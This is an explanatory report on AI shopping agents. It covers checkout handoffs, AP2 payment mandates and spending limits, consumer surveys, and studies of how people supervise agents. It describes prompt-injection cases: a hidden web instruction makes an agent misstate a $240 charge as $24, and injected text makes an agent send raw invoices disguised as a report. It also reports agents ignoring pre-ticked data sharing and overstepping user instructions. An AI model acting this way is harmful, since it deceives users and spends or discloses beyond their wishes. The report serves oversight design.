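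A payment screen could let the buyer check the order without relying as much on either company's design. In September 2025, Vasilii Trofimchuk of the payments company Block opened a discussion in W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2025) about adding line items to Secure Payment Confirmation, a browser feature for approving payments. He had both ordinary purchases and purchases by agents in mind. With line items, the bank's request in the coffee example could also show the $4 extra, if the list was accurate.

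### One view for people and agents

In all these designs, a person returns to a screen after an agent has worked elsewhere. The person and the agent could instead use the same interface throughout. Gao (2026) argues for this in *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, using Affora, a set of web components and design rules published in September.

Gao starts by distinguishing what a page shows from what its code makes explicit. A coloured box can look like a button to a person without the code identifying it as one. A menu's choices may be missing from the code until someone opens the menu, and a message such as "Saved" may vanish before an agent next reads the page. Affora's components keep controls, choices and results explicit in the code, and let designers vary the colours, fonts and layout.

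The way a website's components are coded can considerably affect how well agents use them. Gao built sixty kinds of component in plain HTML and in eight popular component libraries, and gave agents the same tasks in each. A mid-tier model succeeded 91% of the time with plain HTML and 68–87% with the libraries. In a separate series of repairs, correcting how the code described the controls raised success from 43% to 67%. Exposing the available choices and the current state as well raised it to 90%.

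On a harder set of tasks, agents completed 28 of 33 attempts with the ordinary interface, 32 with a separate file of written instructions, and all 33 with Affora. Agents using WebMCP-style tools succeeded in all 55 attempts, but on a different set of actions, so the scores don't show which approach is better. The results suggest, though, that a shop doesn't need a shared interface just to make an agent reliable.

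The benefits were also uneven on software that Gao hadn't designed. Success at finding items behind unhelpful labels rose from 23% to 64% in one administrative application but hardly changed in two others. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Affora's published rules made no difference: agents succeeded in 9 of 117 attempts before and after. That rose to 80 of 117 only when Gao added a rule for the store's type of hidden button. All the tests used small and mid-tier models, so stronger agents might gain less.

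Affora's biggest limitation for oversight is that nobody tested it with people. Gao suggests that a shared interface could show a supervisor what has changed, what has failed and what they can reverse, but presents this as a design implication, not a finding. A useful test would put a wrong item or an unexpected renewal into an order and compare how often people notice it in a shared view and in a chat summary.

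In one of Affora's experiments, adding a confirmation step made the agents' tasks longer. The experiment measured only the agents' performance, and Gao cautions that it didn't measure the safety value of confirmation. The step may still be worth keeping for the person's sake.

With a shared view, the person and the agent at least see the same order. But a shared view also keeps the pop-ups, misleading buttons and extra reading that structured interfaces can avoid.

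People working on WebMCP have disagreed about how it relates to improving HTML, the language of web pages. According to W3C minutes, Saron Yitbarek described the problem WebMCP tackles as specific to HTML at the Community Group's June 25 meeting. By August 20, according to later minutes, the group's chair was describing better HTML as a different problem that complements WebMCP.

Gao also thinks the approaches can coexist, with agents acting through tools while the important results appear on a screen for people to inspect. UCP already has most of what a shop would need for this. Under UCP, shops should provide a continue_url at every stage before an order is finished, and platforms may use it even when the shop hasn't asked for a handoff. A platform could put a "View this order at the shop" link beside every purchase. The agent would still have the speed of the structured interface, and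 a suspicious buyer could open the shop's checkout before approving anything.

### What should trigger a handoff, and whose screen should appear

The main designs make these choices differently:

| Design | When a person comes in | Who decides | Whose screen the buyer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCP without mandates | Before every purchase, and whenever the shop flags a problem | The protocol's rules and the shop | The platform's, or the shop's after a handoff |
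| Shopify, for most partners | Before every purchase | Shopify | The shop's |
| WebMCP's requestUserInteraction | When the tool's code calls for it | The site | The site's |
| ChatGPT since Instant Checkout ended | Before every purchase | OpenAI | The shop's |

Asking before every purchase is simple and doesn't depend on anyone recognising a risky order. But it treats a $12 soap refill the same as a $1,200 laptop, and people may stop reading the requests. A designer who wants the agent to ask less often needs other triggers in addition to a high price.

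The user's original request is a good basis for deciding when to involve them. The same software checks that could reject an unrequested extra or a recurring charge could instead pass the decision to the user. Outside shopping, a form with a field for the user's location could trigger a handoff if the original request didn't require sharing it.

Neither the shop nor the platform is well placed to decide alone. The shop knows that a product contains nuts or that a subscription renews, but it loses money if the buyer abandons the order. The platform knows what the user asked for but may not understand every product. It makes sense to let either one call for a handoff that the other cannot cancel. UCP comes close, because the shop can require a handoff and the platform can start one for its own reasons.

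The choice of screen depends on whether the buyer has more reason to distrust the platform or the shop. A platform can show orders from every shop in the same layout, with the total and any recurring charge in the same place. The shop's page has the full terms, so the buyer doesn't have to rely on the platform to pass them on. An embedded checkout shows the shop's version inside the app, but the shop still controls the layout and can use it to steer the buyer.

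### Rules that nobody checks

These arrangements can fail most simply if the seller never asks for a review. Under UCP, the shop sets the status, chooses the severity of its messages and decides which warnings are disclosures. A shop that profits from forgotten subscriptions has little reason to flag them. The buyer should still see the order on a trusted screen before paying, but if the shop doesn't mark the renewal for display, that screen may show only the coffee and $34.95. Once a mandate replaces the buyer's final approval, the buyer may not see the order at all before the payment goes through.

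A platform can also fail to show the buyer a warning that the shop sent. Suppose the coffee shop marks its renewal price as a disclosure, but the platform shows the buyer only a language model's summary, which omits the price. That breaks UCP's rule that the platform must show the warning next to the item. The buyer can't object because they don't know the warning existed.

The shop may not know whether the platform displayed a warning, because UCP's disclosure rules don't require the platform to report it and the shop can't see the platform's screen. A shop that wants to be sure can force a handoff and show the warning on its own page. If the handoff would lose sales, it is easier for the shop to send the disclosure and assume the platform showed it.

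Outsiders could test fairly cheaply whether platforms show the disclosures that shops send. A consumer group could set up a shop with a few products, attach a disclosure to each, order them through different platforms and compare what the shop sent with what appeared on screen. The test would work best on platforms that follow UCP's rule about deterministic screens, because the same reply from the shop should produce the same display each time. A summary written by a language model might include the renewal price during the test but omit it for the next customer.

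## Approving limits in advance instead of each purchase

A user who asks an agent to buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale may be asleep when that happens. If the agent has to wait for approval, the tickets may sell out. The user could instead approve limits beforehand, such as the seller, the maximum amount to spend and a deadline, and let the agent complete any purchase within them.

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard for recording such approvals. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, Google created the protocol, announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in. Its signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay are called mandates. Older descriptions, such as one from PayPal, use the names "cart mandate" and "intent mandate", which version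 0.2 no longer uses.

### Five roles, and one screen without a language model

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

| Role | Job in the coffee order |
|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the coffee, fills the cart and places the order |
| Merchant | The coffee shop, which sets the price and supplies the order |
| Credential provider | A digital wallet, for example, which decides whether to release a payment token (a code that stands in for the card) |
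| Merchant payment processor | Collects the money for the shop |
| Trusted surface | The screen that shows the user a mandate and asks for approval |

One company can fill several roles. A platform might provide the agent, the wallet and the trusted surface.

A language model may handle messages for any role except the trusted surface, but ordinary code must do all the checking. The reason is prompt injection, which AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes nobody can currently prevent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. For example, a hidden instruction on a website might lead an agent to request approval for $240 while telling the user that the coffee costs $24. If a language model also produced the approval screen, the same instruction might change the amount there. Ordinary code shows the amount in the mandate, so the user would see $240.

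The trusted surface can be a bank's app, a browser, the phone's operating system or a separate part of the agent's own app. It can sign with a key linked to a credential the user holds, perhaps from their bank, or with the platform's own key. If it uses the platform's key, the shop has to rely on the platform's assurance that the user approved anything. AP2 requires the platform to prevent the agent from accessing this key.

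### Signing an order or signing limits

AP2 has two types of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers how much to pay, to whom and from which card, and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. This split lets the wallet handle the payment without receiving details of what the user is buying.

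AP2 calls a purchase "human present" if the user is available when the order is ready. The trusted surface shows the exact order, and the user approves both mandates, perhaps with a fingerprint. For the user, this is much like reviewing an order on an ordinary checkout page, which can often replace this step, according to AP2.

In a "human not present" purchase, the user signs before any order exists. The agent first states its interpretation of the user's request. The user then approves two open mandates, which contain the constraints an order must meet. When the agent later finds something that fits, it signs the closed mandates for that order with its own key. The user may not see the order until after the agent has paid.

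If the shop can't confirm that it can meet the request, or can't check one of the constraints, it can still return an error and ask the user to approve the finished order.

### How the signatures fit together

AP2 relies on digital signatures and hashes, both common tools. A digital signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. One record can therefore identify another by including its hash.

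When the user is absent, the coffee purchase would go like this, following AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The user approves the limits, and the trusted surface signs both open mandates. The open payment mandate includes the hash of the open checkout mandate, so the agent can't use it with a different one. Both name the agent's key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without that key.
2. The shop prepares the final order and signs it. The agent can't alter the price or the items without breaking the shop's signature.
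3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain the hash of the shop's signed order, and each contains the hash of the open mandate that permits it.
4. The credential provider checks the signatures and compares the payment with the user's payment limits. If everything fits, it releases a payment token.
5. The shop checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets the limits in the open checkout mandate.
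6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The shop and the processor then send back signed receipts.

If the agent changed one bag to three after the shop had signed, the hashes would no longer match and the shop would reject the order. The agent also can't avoid these checks by leaving out the mandate. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, once a shop and a platform have agreed to use AP2 for a checkout, neither may go back to an unprotected checkout.

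The checkout limits are weak because the shop itself checks them. If the user allowed only one bag of coffee and the shop adds something else, the shop is supposed to notice and refuse the sale. The payment companies normally don't see the checkout mandate, so they can't catch the mismatch. A limit on the amount or the payee is safer because the credential provider, which isn't the seller, checks it. If a dishonest shop ignored the checkout limits, the records would still show the mismatch in a later dispute.

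### The $40 limit

Suppose the buyer is willing to pay this coffee shop up to $40, before Friday. The open payment mandate could contain these constraints, using an invented shop:

```json
[
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [{ "id": "shop_1", "name": "Example Coffee" }] },
  { "type": "payment.amount_range",
    "currency": "USD", "max": 4000 },
  { "type": "payment.execution_date",
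    "not_after": "2026-12-10T23:59:59Z" }
]
```

On Wednesday the agent presents the order for $34.95. It passes all three checks: the money is going to the named shop, the total is below $40, and the deadline hasn't passed. The credential provider then releases the token. The $4 extra that the buyer never asked for also goes through, because the total is below $40 even with it included.

A small mistake in writing a limit could block a purchase the user wanted or let the agent overspend. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50. A developer who wrote 40.00 to match would set a limit of 40 cents, and the wallet would reject the coffee. The constraint for a total budget doesn't specify cents, and its example is 1000.00. If that means dollars, a developer who wrote a $40 budget in cents, as 4000, would let the agent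 spend $4,000.

### Looking for a limit that stops the renewal

The coffee order also commits the buyer to monthly renewals at $42.95. AP2 defines ten types of constraint, two for checkout mandates and eight for payment mandates:

| Constraint | What it limits | Would it stop the renewal? |
|---|---|---|
| `checkout.allowed_merchants` | Which sellers the agent may use | No, the user approved this seller |
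| `checkout.line_items` | Which products, and how many | Only if the subscription has its own product ID |
| `payment.allowed_payees` | Who may receive the money | No, the user approved this shop |
| `payment.allowed_payment_instruments` | Which card or account the agent may use | No, the user approved this card |
| `payment.allowed_pisps` | Which company may initiate the payment | No |
| `payment.amount_range` | The size of a payment | No, this payment is $34.95 |
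| `payment.budget` | The total the agent spends with the mandate | No, the agent pays only once |
| `payment.agent_recurrence` | How often the agent may reuse the mandate | No, the shop makes the later charges |
| `payment.execution_date` | When the payment may happen | No, this payment is before Friday |
| `payment.reference` | Which checkout mandate the payment belongs to | No |

The recurrence constraint gives the agent permission to use the same payment mandate again, for example monthly, up to a maximum of 12 payments. It doesn't govern a seller's renewals. J.P. Morgan's *Recurring payments* explains that the customer starts the first card payment and authorises later ones, which the merchant then starts. Leaving the recurrence constraint out of the mandate therefore stops the agent from buying coffee every month, but doesn't forbid it from buying a subscription once.

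A list of approved products is more likely to catch the subscription. The user can approve one bag of coffee by its product ID, and the shop checks the order against that approval. If the shop sells the subscription under another ID, the order fails because the user didn't approve that product. If both have the same ID and the shop describes the renewal in a separate field, the order passes. The list can also catch the $4 extra if the shop lists it as a product, because the order then contains two items and the user approved one. It wouldn't catch a $4 fee that the shop added outside the order's list of products.

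AP2 might still stop the renewal when the shop tries to collect payment. The credential provider releases a token for a specific transaction, so the shop may be unable to charge the buyer next month. This depends on how the provider's tokens work and whether the shop already has the buyer's card on file. If the shop had to present a new payment mandate for $42.95, the $40 limit would block it, but none of the constraints requires a new mandate.

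Developers can also add constraints, and "no recurring charges" would be a useful one. They would have to define its name, its fields and how to check it. AP2 requires anyone who receives an unknown constraint to treat it as failed, so a shop that didn't support the new one would have to refuse the order or bring the user back to approve it. This is safe, but users would get many extra approval requests until most shops supported the constraint.

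Other payment systems already have ways to describe a seller's future charges. In *Subscription*, part of the MPP protocol for payments between programs, the customer authorises a fixed amount once, and the seller can collect it at most once per billing period. A single authorisation wouldn't fit the coffee offer, because its price rises after the first month. Google Pay lets merchants state an introductory period, how often they will charge, whether the amount can vary and how long the charges will last. AP2 could use those fields in a constraint.

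### A ceiling that holds when the agent is wrong

The main benefit of a mandate is that it limits the loss without relying on the agent's judgement. If a deceived agent tried to spend $400 or pay an unknown seller under the coffee mandate, the credential provider's code would block the payment. AP2 describes the worst case as "strictly bounded".

For repeated purchases, the user can combine limits. A mandate for up to $40 a month, with a maximum of 12 payments, lets the agent spend up to $480. Adding a total budget of $200 would cap spending at that amount instead.

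An agent could exceed the limit by using the same mandate twice. The agent's software must not sign a second order until it receives a receipt rejecting the first, and AP2 suggests enforcing this with ordinary code. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may also reject overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If the agent's safeguard failed and none of those companies checked for overlapping orders, two $34.95 orders could each pass the $40 limit. A wallet that counts every use of a mandate would prevent this.

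The ceiling also covers only payments made through the mandate. If the shop can charge the card directly for renewals, a buyer who signed a limit of $40 could pay $507.40 over twelve deliveries.

### Bad purchases within the limits

A poor choice can satisfy every constraint. The agent can buy this coffee and ignore the cheaper rival, because both cost less than $40. The limit could also encourage a seller who knew about it to charge $39.95. AP2 makes the limit harder for sellers to see by putting it in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, but a shop that processes its own payments might still see it.

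Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification for proving what a user authorised, has a similar gap. One of its examples is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Software can enforce the amount, payee and merchant, but product names, brands, colours and sizes are only informational. A $299 racket in the wrong size would therefore pass unless the user had limited the purchase to particular product IDs.

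Users can also forget to limit something, or have no way to limit it. The sample order in AP2's documentation includes "30-day returns" and "Standard Shipping", but none of the ten constraints covers returns or delivery, so an order that the buyer can't return would pass. In one of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to limit, but there is no constraint for "close to the main stage". The agent would have to list the product IDs of suitable seats, and those IDs may not exist before the sale opens.

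The hardest problem to notice is a mandate that the agent has written badly. The trusted surface displays what the agent drafts, so the user can see an error such as $400 instead of $40. But if the user asked for a single purchase and the agent leaves that condition out, the user has to remember it to notice that it is missing. A trusted surface could help by always showing the same list of limits, including a line such as "Recurring charges: no limit set", so that the user might notice the omission.

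These errors become more serious the longer a mandate lasts. A one-hour mandate, like the sample in AP2's documentation, leaves little time for the user's plans to change, but Mastercard's draft allows 24 hours to 30 days for an agent acting alone. AP2 recommends, but doesn't require, that agents' apps let users manage their active mandates and notify users when the agent acts.

### Direct debits, subscriptions and spending caps

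People approved payments in advance long before they had software agents. With a direct debit, a customer allows a company to collect money from their bank account, and the amount can change from bill to bill. A card subscription also lets the seller initiate later payments. Both suit regular bills from a company the customer trusts, but they give the seller much of the control over when and how much the customer pays.

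With an AP2 mandate, the buyer's side has that control. The user sets the maximum, and the agent starts the payment. This suits a single purchase or an irregular one, such as buying coffee when it runs out. It is less suited to a seller's subscription, because mandates have no standard way to specify what the seller may charge later.

A simple spending cap can work better there. Suppose the buyer paid for the coffee with a prepaid card holding $40 and never added more money. After the first payment, $5.05 would remain, so the card company would decline the $42.95 renewal. The company could do this without knowing the charge was for a subscription, because the card's balance limits all the money the shop can take. But the company would also decline a renewal the buyer wanted, and the cap wouldn't stop the agent from spending the $40 at the wrong shop.

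Card companies are now trying to cover recurring purchases. EMVCo, a technical body owned by six card networks, published a draft framework for agent payments on September 1, 2026, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026). The draft proposes shared services for registering what a customer has allowed and checking it before, during and after a payment. A customer might tell an agent to keep ordering dog food but spend no more than $80 a month, and several companies may need to see the same running total to enforce that limit. The draft imposes no requirements on merchants yet, and EMVCo accepted comments on it until the end of September.

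### How many people would let an agent pay

Survey results vary widely on how many people want agents to pay without asking. The University of St.Gallen's *AI agents in online retail* (2026) reports that only 5% of just under 3,000 people surveyed in Switzerland, Germany and Austria trusted an agent to handle a whole purchase independently. About one in ten could imagine letting it do so, but almost half would let an agent compare prices or look for special offers.

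A survey by the marketing agency Croud found that 69% of Americans were open to AI making purchases without approval for each one, as ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported. But in a survey by the payments company NMI, 76% of respondents said they wouldn't let AI complete purchases for them, according to The Paypers.

The wording probably explains part of this. Being "open to" an unapproved purchase could mean letting an agent reorder soap once, while trusting it with a whole purchase sounds like a larger commitment. Chain Store Age reported that in a survey by the consulting firm Accenture, 9% of respondents would let an agent shop and pay on its own, while 32% would let it make the final choice within limits such as price if they made the payment themselves.

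Survey questions about specific amounts are closer to what AP2 offers. The payments company Ecommpay found that 21.3% of respondents wouldn't let an agent spend anything, and 44.3% would let it spend only up to £100 or €100. In Visa's survey, six in ten wouldn't allow any spending without approval, according to Chain Store Age. The surveys may have covered different countries, and Ecommpay's results varied by country, with 32.2% of UK respondents refusing all agent spending.

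Most of these sponsors have a commercial interest in the results. SEON, which sells fraud prevention software, surveyed 2,026 American adults. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card even for a purchase they had requested. That result helps SEON sell its software, and Croud, an agency that advises brands on selling through AI, benefits similarly from its own result. The university has less of a commercial interest, but its survey covers only German-speaking countries. None of the reported results concerns a signed mandate with a named seller and a deadline, so they don't show how many people would accept one.

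Even people who expect to use agents tend to want low limits. YouGov found that 81% of likely adopters wouldn't be comfortable with an agent spending more than $100 without authorisation, and 48% wouldn't allow more than $25. Almost half of them would therefore still want the agent to ask before placing the $34.95 coffee order.

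## Whether people check what an agent asks them to approve

A buyer who tells an agent to ask before spending $34.95 still has to read the request, perhaps during a meeting, and notice if something is wrong. Psychologists began studying this kind of checking decades before shopping agents existed, mostly with pilots and plant operators in mind. Since 2025, researchers have also tested it in people who supervise AI agents.

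### Watching a machine that usually works

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argued that automating a job often turns the person who did it into a supervisor who has to step in when the machine fails. One of her ironies, as summarised in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), is that supervisors lose the experience they need to step in effectively because the machine does the routine work. Similarly, a shopper who has let an agent buy the coffee for a year may not know what coffee and shipping normally cost, and so may not notice a bad price in a request for approval.

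Automation complacency is when a person monitoring an automated system checks it too little. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, measured it by having 24 adults do three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and monitored software that was meant to correct the pointer on any of four gauges when it drifted out of range. When the software missed a fault, they had ten seconds to press a key. They knew that the software was imperfect and that they were responsible for catching its mistakes.

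Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half the participants, the software caught the same number in every block, 14 for some people and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. After the fourth block, people with the alternating software caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. People with the constant software caught far fewer. They improved when the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, but they did not fully catch up.

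It made no significant difference whether the constant software missed two faults per block or seven. The researchers attributed this to people quickly forming a fixed view of a machine that always behaves the same way, and then no longer questioning it. They warned that complacency could also be a problem with automation that works at least 99% of the time.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that participants detected the faults very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, however reliable the software was.

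A related problem is automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared people who monitored simulated flight instruments with and without an automated aid that was usually right. People with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it.

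Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency mainly appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They also found that training and instructions don't reliably prevent automation bias. In an earlier review, *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley wrote that people monitor a system less well when its display doesn't make the system's current state obvious.

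### From the cockpit to the shop

Some of these conditions are common when people use shopping agents. People delegate purchases partly so they can do something else in the meantime. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people try Magentic-UI, a Microsoft web agent that shows its steps and asks for approval. Eight wanted to leave it running while they worked on other things. A good agent is also consistent, so its user may see dozens of correct orders before the first wrong one.

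Other conditions in a shop are better for checking. In the simulator, a gauge fault disappeared after ten seconds even if nobody noticed it, but a request for approval can stay open until the buyer answers. Buyers are also spending their own money, and they may place only a few orders a week, whereas the people in the simulator had to watch for faults continuously.

But judging an order can be harder than seeing whether a gauge's pointer is in range, because a buyer has to remember what they asked for and know what a normal order looks like. The cockpit research is a good reason to expect people to check too little, but we can't use its detection rates to estimate how many bad purchases they would catch.

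### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* studies a situation closer to supervised shopping. The researchers built 16 websites styled after popular shops, social networks and video services, and put one dark pattern on each. They first tested six agents without supervision. Four were general models running in Browser Use: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were products designed to operate a computer.

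All six agents avoided false urgency, shaming and several other kinds of pressure, but usually without recognising them. GPT-4o got past an emotional sales message by picking the first item with a reasonable price. When agents did notice a problem, they often ignored it because fixing it would have taken an extra step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 noted that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked, and left it ticked. Claude also saw a duplicate item in the cart and went on to checkout.

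Operator did best, so the researchers used it to test supervision. They recruited 22 people and didn't tell them the study was about dark patterns. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. They could pause the video, let it play to show they approved, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

| Dark pattern | Operator without supervision | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
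|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected setting (bad default) | Asked the user | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick question | Asked the user | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure | Asked the user | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | Asked the user | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | Asked the user | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Extra item added to the cart | Avoided it | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Bait and switch | Avoided it | 70.0% | 91.7% |
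| Nagging | Avoided it | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Emotional manipulation | Avoided it | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Visual steering | Avoided it | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| Scarcity and popularity claims | Avoided it | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| Claims about what others do | Avoided it | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Added steps, too many options, urgency, shaming | Avoided all four | 100.0% each | 100.0% each |

The researchers wrote that supervision made people less likely to fall for the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows improvement in ten, a tie at 100% in four and a decline in two.

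Operator probably accounts for much of the improvement. Without supervision, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, a supervisor faced with one of the 11 only had to let the run continue. The five patterns where Operator asked are a better test of the supervisor. Supervisors avoided these 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone, but they still let the problem through almost half the time.

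Supervisors often succeeded by being cautious. Many stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, even if they had not identified a trick. They lost nothing by skipping a task, whereas a real buyer who stops an order has to start again or go without the item. Supervisors also nearly always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order.

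People noticed fewer manipulations when they supervised, reporting that they noticed none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Some of this may be because there was less to notice on Operator's route. But several people said they had looked only at the item the agent chose. One accepted the agent's choice of trash bags and realised that they might be too small only after looking at the website again later. Another had not seen any of the alternatives. The researchers call this attentional tunnelling, and it would make the $28 rival hard for the coffee buyer to notice.

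Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, because 22 people did eight tasks in each condition and about half faced each pattern alone and half as supervisors. The decline in people avoiding forced registration could easily be chance, since it is consistent with four out of ten avoiding it alone and three out of twelve avoiding it as supervisors. The improvement for preselected settings, from about four out of twelve people avoiding them to eight out of ten, is more convincing but still needs a larger study.

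Another limitation was that the study used recordings, so participants couldn't correct the agent or take over the browser as they could have with a live agent. Each session lasted only about an hour, so the study couldn't show whether people would keep checking after months of good orders.

### Approving hundreds of commands

Programmers who use coding agents have more practice approving an agent's actions than most people. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

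Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people would catch a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

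Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people check badly. The testers also worked in a test environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, and they might have been more careful with their own files or money. Still, the decline over a session fits the research on complacency, and the artificial setting alone would not obviously cause it.

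Many users no longer want to answer each request. In June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

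Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more critical, and says experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. The data don't show which interpretation is right, because nobody counted how many interruptions were necessary or how many problems users missed. People who approve every step also have less need to interrupt.

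Purchases would be harder to watch and interrupt. A coding agent may work for many minutes in a window the programmer can see, and the programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file. An agent that buys through a shop's server may finish within seconds and show nothing until it has placed the order.

Interviews suggest why people approve requests so readily. One software practitioner interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Another felt that following an agent too closely defeated the purpose of using one. A third had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. These are sensible reactions to deadlines and news, but they don't depend on whether a particular request is bad.

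### Mistakes that come with a good sign

People also tend to check an agent's work less carefully when something suggests that it is fine. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct, partly because the code is hard to review.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested what happens when that guarantee is false. They gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

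Participants found and fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find the mistake, but some of it must have gone into fixing it.

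A visible error made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a task with a hidden mistake came right after one with a visible error, participants caught the hidden mistake 12 of 24 times. When one correct task came in between, they caught it only 1 of 11 times. These groups are small, and over the whole session a visible error did not improve detection. If the pattern holds for shopping, someone who has just returned a wrong order will read the next approval request carefully but may relax after one correct delivery.

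Knowledge of the subject seemed to help more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, but people who often delegated work to AI did no better than those who rarely did. Someone buying coffee knows what they want to drink but may not know the usual terms of a subscription, so they might miss a mistake in those terms.

The $34.95 total could have the same effect as a passed check. It is correct, under the buyer's limit, and equal to the amount in the bank's request, so a buyer may feel they have checked the order without looking for a renewal.

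### How often to ask

The coding figures are a good reason to ask people for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The higher rate shows that the same users don't approve everything automatically, but not that they catch more errors in plans, since a plan gives them more to disagree with.

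For a purchase, this suggests that the agent should ask for approval once, when the order is ready to place, instead of asking separately to search, fill the cart and enter an address. An agent that buys something a few times a week would then take months to make the 50 requests that some testers saw in a single session. Nobody seems to have measured whether people pay less attention to purchase requests over months.

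Software could reduce the number of requests further by asking only about unusual orders, though false alarms limit how well this works. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 orders have a problem. A program flags nine of them, but also 5% of the 990 good orders, which is about 50. The buyer then sees about 59 requests instead of 1,000, and about one in seven is a real problem instead of one in a hundred. The buyer has more reason to read each request, but most are still false alarms, and one bad order goes through without a request. *Humans and Automation* warns that people commonly stop using systems that raise too many false alarms, and that designers often overlook how rare the real problems are.

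A program can also do some of the checking. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment with the testers. The testers rejected only six commands that the automated check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%. Human review would probably add more when an agent is shopping, because people know things about their own wishes that no program can check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where its agent had overstepped a user's instructions, the automated check missed 17%.

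### What the request should show

A request that accurately describes the next step can still hide a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user has no reason to refuse. Similarly, a request to pay a coffee shop $34.95 can hide the mistake the agent made earlier, when it chose the subscription.

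Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of such a request on 80 people, 20 per version. Each person judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
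| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
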